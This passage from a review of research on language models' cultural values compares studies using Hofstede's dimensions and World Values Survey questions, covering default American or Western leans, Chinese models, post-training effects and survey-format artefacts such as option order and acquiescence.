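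The researchers corrected for this with a "deviation ratio", which is a country's distance from the 20-country average divided by the models' error for that country. A model that gave the average profile for every country would score exactly 1. The United States scored 1.99 and Germany 1.13, while Japan, India and Spain were barely above 1. The other 15 countries scored below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh, so the models did worse on them than if they had always given the average. The researchers had first stretched the models' scores to a common range, which may have enlarged the errors, but this less easily explains the gap between the United States and the other countries.

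JEV, the model from September 2026, also had mixed results. When its persona changed from American to Saudi, its scores moved most of the way in the published direction, but Asseri and Asseri also measured the total error, which includes movement in wrong directions. The error was 62 per cent in English and 60 per cent in Arabic, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 per cent is as bad as showing no difference between the personas. In English, the individualism score fell by 74 points, close to the published difference of 66, and the power distance score rose by 37, compared with a published difference of 55. Most of the error came from long-term orientation, where the score moved in the opposite direction to the published difference.

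### How American the default answers are

When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models in *The American Ghost in the Machine* scored closest to the United States: DeepSeek-V3.1 (52 points away), GPT-5 (87), DeepSeek-V3 (97), GPT-4.1 (108) and Claude Opus 4 (114). GPT-4 (89) and Llama 3.1 (68) were closest to Iran. Mistral Large was far from all six countries.

Iran, India and France were the three countries nearest to both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4. A model with middling scores on every dimension would also be closest to India and Iran, followed by France, so the two models' answers probably didn't resemble those of any particular country.

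The American-leaning models are different. DeepSeek-V3 was 97 points from the United States and 314 from China, while the blank profile would be 109 and 159 points away, so its scores were clearly not middling and lay on the side away from China. The exact distances are still not very reliable. In this study DeepSeek-V3.1 looks much more American than GPT-5, but *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, which gave both models the same instruction, put them almost level at 76 and 77 points.

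Studies with other questions and more countries found that the models lean Western rather than specifically American. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) put ten WVS questions to five GPT models in English, and found their default answers closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, when models answered as "a human" in English, their agreement was 0.82 with Americans and 0.81 with the Dutch and the Germans. That difference is too small to show which country the models resemble most. Changing the language of the prompt made little difference, and when the same models were asked in Hindi, their agreement was 0.70 with Americans and 0.25 with Indians.

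| Study | Whom the model answers as | Questions | Countries available for comparison | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nobody named, three languages | Generated situations | United States, Germany, China | United States |
| *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* | An average human, English | Ten from the WVS | 107 countries and territories | English-speaking and Protestant European countries |
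| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | "A human", 11 languages | 23 from the WVS | 11 countries | Germany, United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| *The American Ghost in the Machine* | An average person, English | VSM 2013 | Six countries | United States for five models, Iran for two |
| Asseri and Asseri | Nobody named, two languages | VSM 2013 | The model's own American and Saudi personas | American personas, but distinct from both |

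The fourth column explains much of the conflict. *The American Ghost in the Machine* offered its models only two Western countries, and one of them, France, has unusual scores for the West, so an answer typical of Denmark or Canada would have counted as American. Among 107 countries and territories, the United States is one of a large group. Similarly, Japan is among the four favoured countries because its people answer the 23 questions much as Germans, Dutch people and Americans do, so a model close to one of these countries will be fairly close to all of them.

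The choice of questions matters just as much. On the WVS questions in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, GPT-4 leaned towards the same four countries as the other nine models, but its answers to the VSM in *The American Ghost in the Machine* were middling. GPT-4 may have Western views on divorce and religion and no distinctive ones on what makes a good job. A finding of "cultural bias" on some subjects may therefore not apply to others, such as workplace advice.

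Models of the same family can also differ. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* found bigger differences between the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2 than between Llama 2 and a competitor. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, GPT-4 falls in the middle, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 lean American. A finding about "ChatGPT" or "Llama" therefore means little without a version number, and it may not hold for the next release. The newest general-purpose models compared here, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so none of these results describes the leading models of late 2026.

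There is good evidence that models from 2023 to 2025 lean Western on moral and religious questions. Two independent studies found this, across many languages and in models from American, European and Chinese companies. The evidence that models lean American on Hofstede's own dimensions is weaker. The result depends on the model and the constants, and no study in the table compared VSM answers with those of more than a handful of countries.

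### What could cause the lean

The amount of text available from each country might explain why models match some countries better than others. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found a very strong correlation between a country's share of web content, estimated from its main language, and its deviation ratio. But the United States is far ahead of all other countries on both measures, and a single extreme point can produce a high correlation by itself. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found a result that text in the right language does not explain. Llama 3.1 agreed much better with people in the Netherlands and Japan than with Indians and Brazilians, although Meta tuned it for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese.

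Later training can also change the answers. Masoud and colleagues compared two chat models built on Llama 2, one tuned on English instructions and the other on Chinese. When asked how proud it was of its nationality, the Chinese version answered "very proud" whether responding as an American, a Chinese person or an Arab. The English version answered "not very proud" as an American and gave no answer for the other two. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and both gave such similar answers to many questions that their overall scores were poor.

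*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, published in October 2026, tested this stage with a controlled experiment that used Hofstede's dimensions but not his questionnaire. The researchers used the two-option situations of Wang and colleagues to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one end of one dimension, such as individualism. They trained a separate copy for each end of all six dimensions. They left every situation about work and family, and a third of the rest, out of the training to see whether the effect would spread to new subjects.

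Early in the first pass through the training data, the models were already choosing the end they were being trained toward in nearly all the new situations, even where they had originally leaned the other way. They also favored that end when they answered in their own words.

Reward training could turn a slight preference among human raters into a model that almost always takes one side. Suppose a model initially gives individualist and collectivist answers equally often, and every individualist answer receives Δ more reward. Training multiplies the odds of an individualist answer by e^(βΔ), where β is larger when training holds the model less tightly to its starting point. If βΔ is 2, the even split becomes 88 to 12. If it is 4, the split becomes 98 to 2.

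The training also made the models harder to steer. At first they could answer from either end of a dimension when instructed to, but they gradually lost the ability to answer from the end opposite to the trained one. Mostly they could no longer recognise which of the two options expressed the opposing value, rather than refusing to choose it. After brief training on that recognition task, Llama 3.1's success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while its default lean remained largely in place.

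A strong default and poor steering are therefore separate properties. Developers could, in principle, restore a model's ability to answer as an Indian without changing its answers when nobody mentions India. This might help with the results above, where naming a country often had little effect. But the instructions in the experiment described a value, such as putting personal choice first, rather than naming a country, so a model that can follow them perfectly may still misrepresent what Indians value.

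The experiment shows that post-training can bias a model in either direction on any of the six dimensions, but not that it caused the Western bias of the models people use. The researchers trained their copies on a single value, whereas companies combine many objectives, and they state that their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models. Finding the cause would require giving the same questionnaire to a commercial model at successive stages of its training, from the raw text predictor to the finished assistant. None of these studies had access to those successive versions.

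## Why most studies tested Western models with fixed answers

Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *LLM-GLOBE* that most studies using Hofstede's dimensions had examined only Western models and mainly asked them to choose between fixed answers. They cited three such studies, too few to show a general pattern.

### Counting models and answer formats

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) lists 23 studies, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, that tested models with the World Values Survey (WVS), Hofstede's dimensions or both. Six used Hofstede's dimensions. Earlier sections discussed three of these, by Arora and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Masoud and colleagues. The other three date from 2024. Kharchenko and colleagues examined whether models' advice fitted the values of 36 countries, Dawson and colleagues compared Malayalam, Yoruba and English, and Li and colleagues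 trained models on generated conversations between people of different cultures.

| Study | Models | Developers' countries | Prompt languages | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | mBERT, XLM, XLM-R | United States | 13 languages | Gap to fill |
| Cao and colleagues | ChatGPT | United States | English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Spanish | Listed options |
| Masoud and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 | United States | English, Arabic, Chinese | Five-point scale |
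| Kharchenko and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma, Command R+ | United States, Canada | Several | Two options |
| Dawson and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemma | United States | English, Malayalam, Yoruba | Listed options |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | United States | Not listed in the review | Listed options |

All six studies used fixed answers, and all the models came from North American companies, except a Chinese-tuned version of Llama 2 that Masoud and colleagues tried in a side experiment. At least five of the studies used languages besides English, and researchers tested an American model in Yoruba before they tested a Chinese model in Chinese.

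The other 17 studies in the table, all based on the WVS, were slightly broader. Two included Alibaba's Qwen, one included AceGPT (a model adapted to Arabic), and one asked open-ended questions.

The table also omits some exceptions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues included Chinese models among the 17 they tested for *CDEval*, but still offered two options per situation. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* gave the VSM 2013 to two sizes of Qwen as well as Llama 2 and Mixtral, but did not report whether Qwen's answers were closer to China's scores. Bhatt and Diaz, whom Kabir and colleagues discuss only in their text, had models write stories and answers for 193 nationalities and compared the variation with Hofstede's scores. With these three added, eight of nine studies used fixed answers and at least six tested only Western models, so the observation from 2024 still holds.

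### Why fixed answers

According to Kabir and colleagues, most WVS studies kept the fixed answer options to match the design of the original survey. The same reason applies to Hofstede's questionnaire, because its formulas require numbers, and a paragraph about work and family would first have to be converted into one.

The other stated reason for using fixed answers is that they are easier to score. Karinshak and colleagues used both formats and note that a numerical reply needs no further work, whereas scoring their free-text answers required four judge models and a set of human ratings to calibrate those models.

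Models' reluctance to talk about their values is a weaker explanation for the use of fixed answers than it seems. When Karinshak and colleagues asked ChatGPT what its values were, it replied that it had none, so they described situations in which the model had to make a decision. Such replies are a reason to ask indirectly, but a questionnaire is only one way to do that. Fixed options also don't guarantee a usable reply. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, two small versions of Llama 2 gave unrecognisable replies to 7 and 24 per cent of the Chinese questions, so the researchers had them answer in English.

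Low cost probably also encouraged researchers to use fixed answers, although few papers mention it. Asseri and Asseri collected 288,000 answers from JEV for about $5.50. JEV is unusually cheap, but any model costs less when it writes one digit instead of a paragraph.

### Why Western models

Researchers seldom explain why they left a model out, so the reasons for testing Western models are mostly inferences. Timing accounts for some of the early choices. Cao and colleagues published their test of ChatGPT in March 2023, six months before Alibaba's technical report on the first Qwen models. Timing is a weaker explanation for the three Hofstede studies from 2024 in the table, which still used only North American models. The researchers may have picked the models that most people were using and that they could already access through an account.

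The languages researchers speak may also affect which models they test. *LLM-GLOBE* and *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, which both tested several Chinese models, came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* came from Singapore. Researchers elsewhere can test Chinese models too, but it is harder for them to check the questions. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, by researchers in Romania and the United States, used Google Translate for its Chinese text, and no Chinese speaker checked the translation.

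Published papers give two reasons for leaving models out. Karinshak and colleagues chose Chinese models for their comparison because these were more capable and more widespread than other models not based on English. The debate study used only two models per country because building and using its dataset already took about 100,000 requests. A lack of human data cannot explain the preference for Western models, since Hofstede's published scores cover China, India and dozens of other countries.

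### What Western models alone cannot show

Suppose GPT-4, Llama and Gemma all give answers close to American scores. The models may have learned mostly from English text. Their developers, all American companies, may have rewarded answers that their staff and raters found sensible. Or the whole industry may train assistants in much the same way, making them agreeable and egalitarian wherever a company is based. All three explanations would lead to the same result, so testing a fourth American model would not help researchers choose between them.

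Testing a Chinese model only partly helps explain why Western models give American-looking answers. If the Chinese model gives them too, the developer's nationality cannot be the whole explanation, but English text and a common training style remain possible causes. If its answers look Chinese, a common training style cannot be the whole explanation, but the cause could be either the Chinese text or the Chinese company. *LLM-GLOBE* cannot separate these two because it defines a Chinese model as one that a Chinese organisation developed *and* trained mainly on Chinese text.

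Separating them would require models that differ in only one respect. The two tuned versions of Llama 2 that Masoud and colleagues compared came closest. Testers could go further by comparing open-weight models from several developers in each country, ideally at successive stages of training.

### "DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior"

The best-known test of Chinese models on Hofstede's questionnaire is *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, published in December 2025. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most participants in psychology experiments. The study compared two DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI. Each model answered in both English and simplified Chinese as an average person with no country named, an average American and an average Chinese person. The study collected 20 completed surveys of 24 questions for each of the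 36 combinations of model, language and persona, giving 17,280 answers in total.

The table gives each condition's total distance from the published American scores, then from the Chinese ones. In the study, a distance of up to 90 points counts as strong alignment and one of up to 120 as soft alignment.

| Model | English, no country | English, American | English, Chinese person | Chinese, no country | Chinese, American | Chinese, Chinese person |
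|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 299 | 119 / 283 | 139 / 177 | 120 / 234 | 92 / 241 | 63 / 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 / 245 | 120 / 318 | 155 / 171 | 145 / 196 | 117 / 251 | 102 / 222 |
| GPT-4 | 192 / 128 | 125 / 189 | 165 / 161 | 185 / 228 | 153 / 251 | 168 / 230 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 216 | 93 / 197 | 130 / 115 | 137 / 186 | 159 / 169 | 137 / 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 / 240 | 106 / 260 | 179 / 161 | 183 / 89 | 187 / 174 | 176 / 93 |
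| GPT-5 | 77 / 223 | 121 / 276 | 268 / 164 | 99 / 213 | 148 / 286 | 182 / 149 |

The DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all 12 of their conditions, while OpenAI's models were closer to China in 10 of 24. Only GPT-4.1, an American model, aligned strongly with China, and only when it answered in Chinese with no country named. The study concludes that the lean towards the United States does not depend on where a company builds its model, and that DeepSeek's models adapt poorly to China.

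Some of these numbers look suspicious. The smallest distance from the United States in the table, 63 points, belongs to DeepSeek-V3 answering in Chinese as a Chinese person. Telling DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 in English to be American moved them 43 to 50 points further from American scores. The study explains the slight overall loss from this instruction by saying that the models already fitted the United States well and had little room to improve. That would explain a lack of improvement, but hardly the 43 to 50 points these three models lost.

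The 20 surveys also provided less information than readers might expect from that many. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six conditions, regardless of language or persona, and exactly 80.5 on indulgence in five of them.

On each dimension, subtracting a model's American persona score from its Chinese persona score removes the study's constants. The next table shows each model's total error against the published differences, calculated from the study's scores. A model that gave identical answers as both personas would have a total error of 236 points.

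| Model | Error in English | Error in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 168 | 241 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 186 | 272 |
| GPT-4o | 192 | 199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 206 | 232 |
| GPT-4 | 256 | 215 |
| GPT-5 | 277 | 127 |

On this measure, the two DeepSeek models were the best of the six in English and the worst in Chinese. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3's Chinese persona scored 17.5 points more individualist than its American one, although China's published score is 71 points lower than America's. The claim that DeepSeek's models cannot represent the difference between the two countries therefore holds only when the questions are in Chinese, which is surprising for Chinese models. The translation may partly explain this. The Chinese questions switch between the formal and informal words for "you", which suggests that nobody edited them closely.

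The finding about default answers is better supported for DeepSeek-V3 than for DeepSeek-V3.1. Re-anchoring the constants to the two countries, as in an earlier section, left DeepSeek-V3.1 with only a slight lean towards the United States. The same calculation puts DeepSeek-V3 at 124 points from the United States and 198 from China, which reduces its American lean from 230 points to 74. Two countries are still a weak basis for the calculation.

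### Other tests of Chinese models

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* tested five American models and five Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V2.5, Zhipu's GLM-4 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5) in April 2025. Both groups matched American values better than Chinese values, and the Chinese models matched American values better than the American models did, whether the questions were in English or Chinese. American models matched each country's values better when questioned in that country's language, while Chinese models matched them better in the other country's language.

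Every prompt in the study named a country, so none tested the models' default answers. The results therefore don't support the study's conclusion that nobody needs to worry about Chinese models imposing misaligned values on users.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* concluded the opposite in February 2026, that models reflect the values of the country that developed them. It tested whether two American and two Chinese models agreed with claims from a debating website. The table shows their average scores on a scale from −2 to 2, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese.

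| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDI | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| IDV | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MAS | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| UAI | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| LTO | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| IVR | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

These figures give the headline little support. On every dimension, the two American models differ from each other by more than the American average differs from the Chinese average. For long-term orientation, the gaps are 0.91 and 0.23. The national pattern looks much clearer in the study's main chart because the chart includes only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, then stretches the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

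The study found that Qwen matched Chinese values closely, while DeepSeek-R1's responses rejected hierarchy much as the American models' did and scored highest of the four on indulgence. DeepSeek's models therefore resemble American ones even when the questions are quite different, though Qwen's results show that not all Chinese models share this trait.

### Why a Chinese model might sit near American scores

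The most obvious possible explanation is the supply of text. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* points out that China's share of web content is small for the size of its economy, so a Chinese company that wants a capable model has good reason to train it on a lot of English text. *The American Ghost in the Machine*, which found that none of the eight models it tested aligned strongly with China, goes further and concludes that models' scores reflect their training data and not their country of origin. However, it did not examine any training data, and Qwen's results are hard to explain with such a simple rule.

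The debate study puts more weight on post-training, arguing that developers are unlikely to have manipulated web-scale text to favour their own values. But developers could favour those values just by choosing how much of each language to include. The study also suggests that DeepSeek may have had international users in mind and treated Western values as the norm among them. This would explain why DeepSeek and Qwen differ, though the study offers no evidence of what either company intended.

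A common training style could have this effect without any such intention. If companies copy one another's guidelines for a good assistant, or train on other companies' model outputs, a model from Hangzhou may pick up ways of responding from San Francisco. None of these studies tested this.

The Chinese scores may also be a poor target. The debate study cites the economist Keyu Jin, who describes Chinese society as a mixture of Confucian hierarchy, socialist equality and fierce competition. On this view, Qwen's greater acceptance of hierarchy might reflect Confucianism, and DeepSeek's rejection of it might reflect socialism. Jin's description may be true of China, but it is too flexible to explain the scores, because almost any result would count as Chinese.

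### Regional models beyond China

The gap that Karinshak and colleagues described has narrowed mainly for Chinese models. Many studies ask questions in other languages, but this does not replace testing models from other places. Asseri and Asseri, for instance, asked their questions in Arabic to JEV, a model trained mainly on English. In their main set-up with no persona, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV's scores in the direction of the published Saudi–American difference on only one of the six dimensions. *CulFiT* uses Hofstede's formulas to score nine cultures, including Arab and Korean culture, but it tests models that its researchers trained for cultural awareness. *The American Ghost in the Machine* mentions efforts in Sweden and Japan to build national models but did not test models from either effort.

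Researchers do test regional models in other ways. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (October 2026) included a version of Jais, an Arabic model from the United Arab Emirates, and used a judge model to rate the cultural appropriateness of its answers from 1 to 5. The paper's dataset gives different preferred answers for different Arab countries. On alcohol, for example, they range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Running the VSM 2013 on Jais would be easy, but comparing the results with Hofstede's old regional score would not show which Arab country the model resembles, because that score treats all of these countries as one culture.

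Answer formats have changed less than the choice of models. In all the 2025 and 2026 studies of Chinese models described above, the model's final answer was a number or a choice of agree or disagree, even when it first had to set out arguments for and against, as in the debate study.

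## Checking whether closed answers are stable

A dimension score is worth interpreting only if the model gives similar answers when the questions are presented slightly differently. Running one version of the questionnaire 50 times does not test this, because the wording and the order of options stay the same.

### How much one answer can do

Saudi Arabia's published uncertainty avoidance score is 34 points higher than that of the United States. The table gives hypothetical model answers to the four questions used to calculate this score, and shows how the score changes if reordering the options shifts one answer, or all four, by one step.

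| Question | Original order | One answer moves | All four move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15. How often the respondent feels nervous (1 = always) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 18. State of health (1 = very good) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 21. A manager can be good without precise answers (1 = strongly agree) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 24. Employees should not break the organisation's rules (1 = strongly agree) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Score, leaving out the constant | −15 | 25 | −15 |

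The original score is 40(2 − 3) + 25(3 − 2) = −15. If the new order changes the answer about nervousness from "sometimes" to "usually", the first term becomes zero and the score rises by 40 points, which is more than the gap between the two countries.

If an order effect shifts all four answers by the same amount, the subtractions in the formula cancel it, so it distorts a Hofstede score only when the shifts are uneven. Uneven shifts are likely, because order should affect an answer more when the model gives two options similar probabilities than when it strongly favors one.

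An order effect that moves a model's Saudi and American answers equally also leaves the difference between them unchanged. Asseri and Asseri gave JEV eight formulations, one of which listed the options in reverse, and the overall Saudi–American difference kept its direction in all eight. Default answers most need checking because they are not compared with a second persona's answers, which could cancel the effect.

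### Five checks

| Change | What a stable preference predicts | What an artefact looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options | The model chooses the same words in their new place | It chooses the same place, which now means something else |
| Reword the question or state the opposite | The answer survives a paraphrase and flips for the opposite statement | The answer changes with the paraphrase, or the model agrees with both statements |
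| Change the number of options | The answer keeps its relative position on the scale | Answers collect in the middle, or scatter when the middle option disappears |
| Change the temperature or random seed | The average stays about the same | The same prompt gives a clearly different average |
| Change the language | Default answers and each persona's answers stay the same | Answers move in ways unrelated to the country |

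A model's score can change with temperature even when its preference stays the same. A model that chooses 2 in 60 per cent of runs and 3 in the rest averages 2.4, but at temperature zero, where it always gives its most likely answer, it averages 2. On the nervousness question, that difference changes the score by 16 points.

Changing the number of options has a similar problem, because Hofstede's formulas need answers from 1 to 5. A tester can spread four options evenly over that range, at 1, 2.33, 3.67 and 5, but a model that used to answer 3 then has to choose a value at least 0.67 higher or lower.

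### Favouring a position

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), an early test of 43 models, found that the order and labels of the options governed the answers. Models favoured options labelled "A", for example. When the researchers randomised the order to correct for this, the answers were close to random, and the models seemed to represent whichever human group had the most evenly spread answers.

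The same kind of mistake is easy to make with the VSM 2013. Random answers average 3 on every question, so the constants alone determine which country the model seems to resemble.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 World Values Survey (WVS) questions, repeating each version of a question 25 times. When they reversed the order of the answer options, the first option moved to last place, and all nine models chose it more often. The increase was between 5 and 189 per cent for eight of the models and more than twentyfold for Llama 3.1 8B.

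Other models lean towards the first option. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to a dilemma, each typical of a different group of cultures, and rotated the responses so that each appeared about equally often in every position. When models chose the Confucian Asian response, it was listed first 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. The rotation kept this lean from favouring any one culture.

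The shifts can be large enough to matter for a Hofstede score. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 of a step on a five-option question. A shift of that size in the nervousness answer alone would change the uncertainty avoidance score by about 32 points.

A conclusion can sometimes hold even when the answers are unstable. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models chose substantially different options when the order of the options changed, but no order made their choices resemble people's.

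### Agreeing with whatever is stated

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this tendency in English, German and Polish. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun's models leaned towards "no" in English, unlike people. The 2026 paper's own tests found strong leanings towards "yes" in some models and "no" in others, including current reasoning models. Both studies used questions with correct answers, so they don't show how strong these leanings are on questions about values.

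Only four of the VSM's 24 questions use an agreement scale. The formula for uncertainty avoidance subtracts one of these from another, so a bias towards agreement that shifts both answers equally cancels out. Power distance and long-term orientation each include only one, on having two bosses and on persistent effort respectively. If a model's answers to these two questions are one step too close to agreement, it scores 25 points higher on both dimensions and looks more hierarchical and forward-looking than its other answers suggest.

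To detect whether a model agrees with statements regardless of their content, a tester can add a statement that means the opposite of the original, such as "Employees may break a rule when that helps the organisation". If the model agrees with both statements, it has not expressed a view about rules.

### Using only part of a scale

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found that models' scores clustered near the middle of most scales. A model that avoids the ends of the answer scale can produce this pattern even if it has learned how countries differ. If it moves every answer halfway towards 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, the differences between countries' scores shrink by half but the countries stay in the same order. A rank correlation across countries would not detect this compression, and a comparison of distances would understate how much the model has learned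 about the differences.

Rupprecht and colleagues found that adding a middle option to a four-option scale moved all the models' answers towards the centre. With eleven options, all but the smallest model chose the middle one significantly more often than any other.

The best number of options depends on what the tester wants. Rupprecht and colleagues found that most models reproduced their answers less reliably on longer scales. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two options gave the worst alignment scores and that results were fairly steady with four or more. Models may repeat their answers more reliably when given two options, but they can't express a moderate view.

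### Wording, sampling and language

Rewording the prompt often changes a model's answer, though usually not by much. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of the prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3 per cent of 249 WVS questions, but on 95.5 per cent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. That may be stable enough for opinion research, but moving to a neighbouring option changes a Hofstede score by between 25 and 40 points.

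*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) separates the effect of wording from that of chance. The study used ten questions from the WVS and its European counterpart, 12 models, and 30 instructions that differed in tone and in how they described an unspecified human respondent. Nguyen and Ahmad also repeated one instruction with ten random seeds. For each model and question, they added the standard deviations across seeds and across wordings, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

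The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. It doesn't directly measure differences between countries, because its denominator is the spread among models, and it rises on questions where the models agree. On a cultural map, however, a change of tone alone moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. All ten models that gave enough answers to be placed still landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, so the general Western lean persisted even though the exact positions shifted.

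Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first replaced a question about the importance of God because the model AceGPT refused to answer it. When they restored the official wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95. Studies that altered the VSM to get answers from every model should also run the official wording and count the refusals.

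Sampling settings seem to matter less. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found no significant difference between temperatures. Answers to its value questionnaire were moderately sensitive to wording, while answers to its decision tasks hardly changed.

Evidence on whether models' answers stay stable across languages is mixed. In *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), 11 models chose between two courses of action in the same situations in English and Russian, and their ranking on two WVS-based value scales was similar in both languages. In an earlier study by the same team, which used Hofstede's dimensions with six models and five languages, one model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers did within one language. The two studies also used different questions and models, so comparing them does not show that Hofstede's dimensions caused the greater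 variation.

A single question can account for part of a language effect. When Asseri and Asseri asked in English whether employees should never break an organisation's rules, JEV's Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American ones. In Arabic, the two groups answered alike. If the personas reflected a stable picture of Saudi and American attitudes, the difference between them would have been the same in both languages.

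### "Randomness, Not Representation"

The broadest challenge to survey-based tests comes from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested three assumptions behind such studies:

- Stability: a model's cultural alignment stays the same when only the format of the test changes.
- Extrapolability: alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
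- Steerability: a prompt can make a model represent a particular culture reliably.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all now old. In the main experiments, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero.

To test stability, Khan and colleagues used 180 four-option questions from international opinion surveys, with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the scale and, separately, asked for the text of an option instead of its number. All five models changed their answers significantly. The shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real shifts may have been larger, because the printed formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the sample, which halves the difference between two conditions of equal size.

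This reversal tests the effect of numbering as well as position. The numbers stayed in ascending order while the texts changed places, so 1 went from "Very important" to "Not at all important". Rupprecht and colleagues instead kept each number with its text. A model that tends to choose 2 regardless of its text would fail the first test but could pass the second, so running both helps to separate a preference for a number from a preference for a position.

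Khan and colleagues also tested stability indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs, with one letter for each end of a Hofstede dimension. The five models then judged 100 pairs per dimension. The table shows how much four changes to the task shifted the models' preferences. An asterisk marks p < 0.01.

| Dimension | Comparing letters or rating each alone | Four, five or six options | Manager, applicant or career coach | With or without reasons |
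|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDV | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| IVR | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| LTO | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| MAS | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| PDI | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| UAI | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The two middle columns use a different measure from the outer ones, so only figures in the same column are comparable. Thirteen of the 24 effects are significant at this level, and asking for reasons had the largest effect. But some of the changes to the prompts were substantive. The manager's prompt described an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer a forward-looking applicant, and long-term orientation had the largest effect in that column.

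The researchers tested extrapolation with a version of the VSM rewritten in the third person, with an agreement scale for every question. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how well each new grouping matched the first. On a scale where 1 means identical groups, the match was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more.

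The published human scores behaved in much the same way, so the pattern is not specific to models. Hofstede kept the dimensions separate because a country's position on one does not determine its position on another. Part of the rise also comes from the method, which compares each smaller set with a grouping that already includes it. The result still shows that scoring like Americans on individualism alone is not enough to call a model American.

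In the steerability test, the models answered the 180 opinion questions as if they were people from each of the 15 countries. The distance between their answers and the human answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between different countries' human answers. A prompt optimised on half the questions, using human answers as examples, reduced this ratio to 1.94.

Neither ratio is easy to interpret. The human figures describe whole countries, and an individual would also be far from a national average. If individual answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, one person would be roughly twice as far from the averages as countries are from each other, which is about the same ratio as for the optimised prompt. The ratio of 6.14 looks too large. If 0.114 is the typical standard deviation of country averages on a question, two countries differ by about 0.16,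 and six times that is nearly the whole scale. A mismatch between the models' answer codes and the human ones could explain this, and the examples in the optimised prompt would have helped to correct it.

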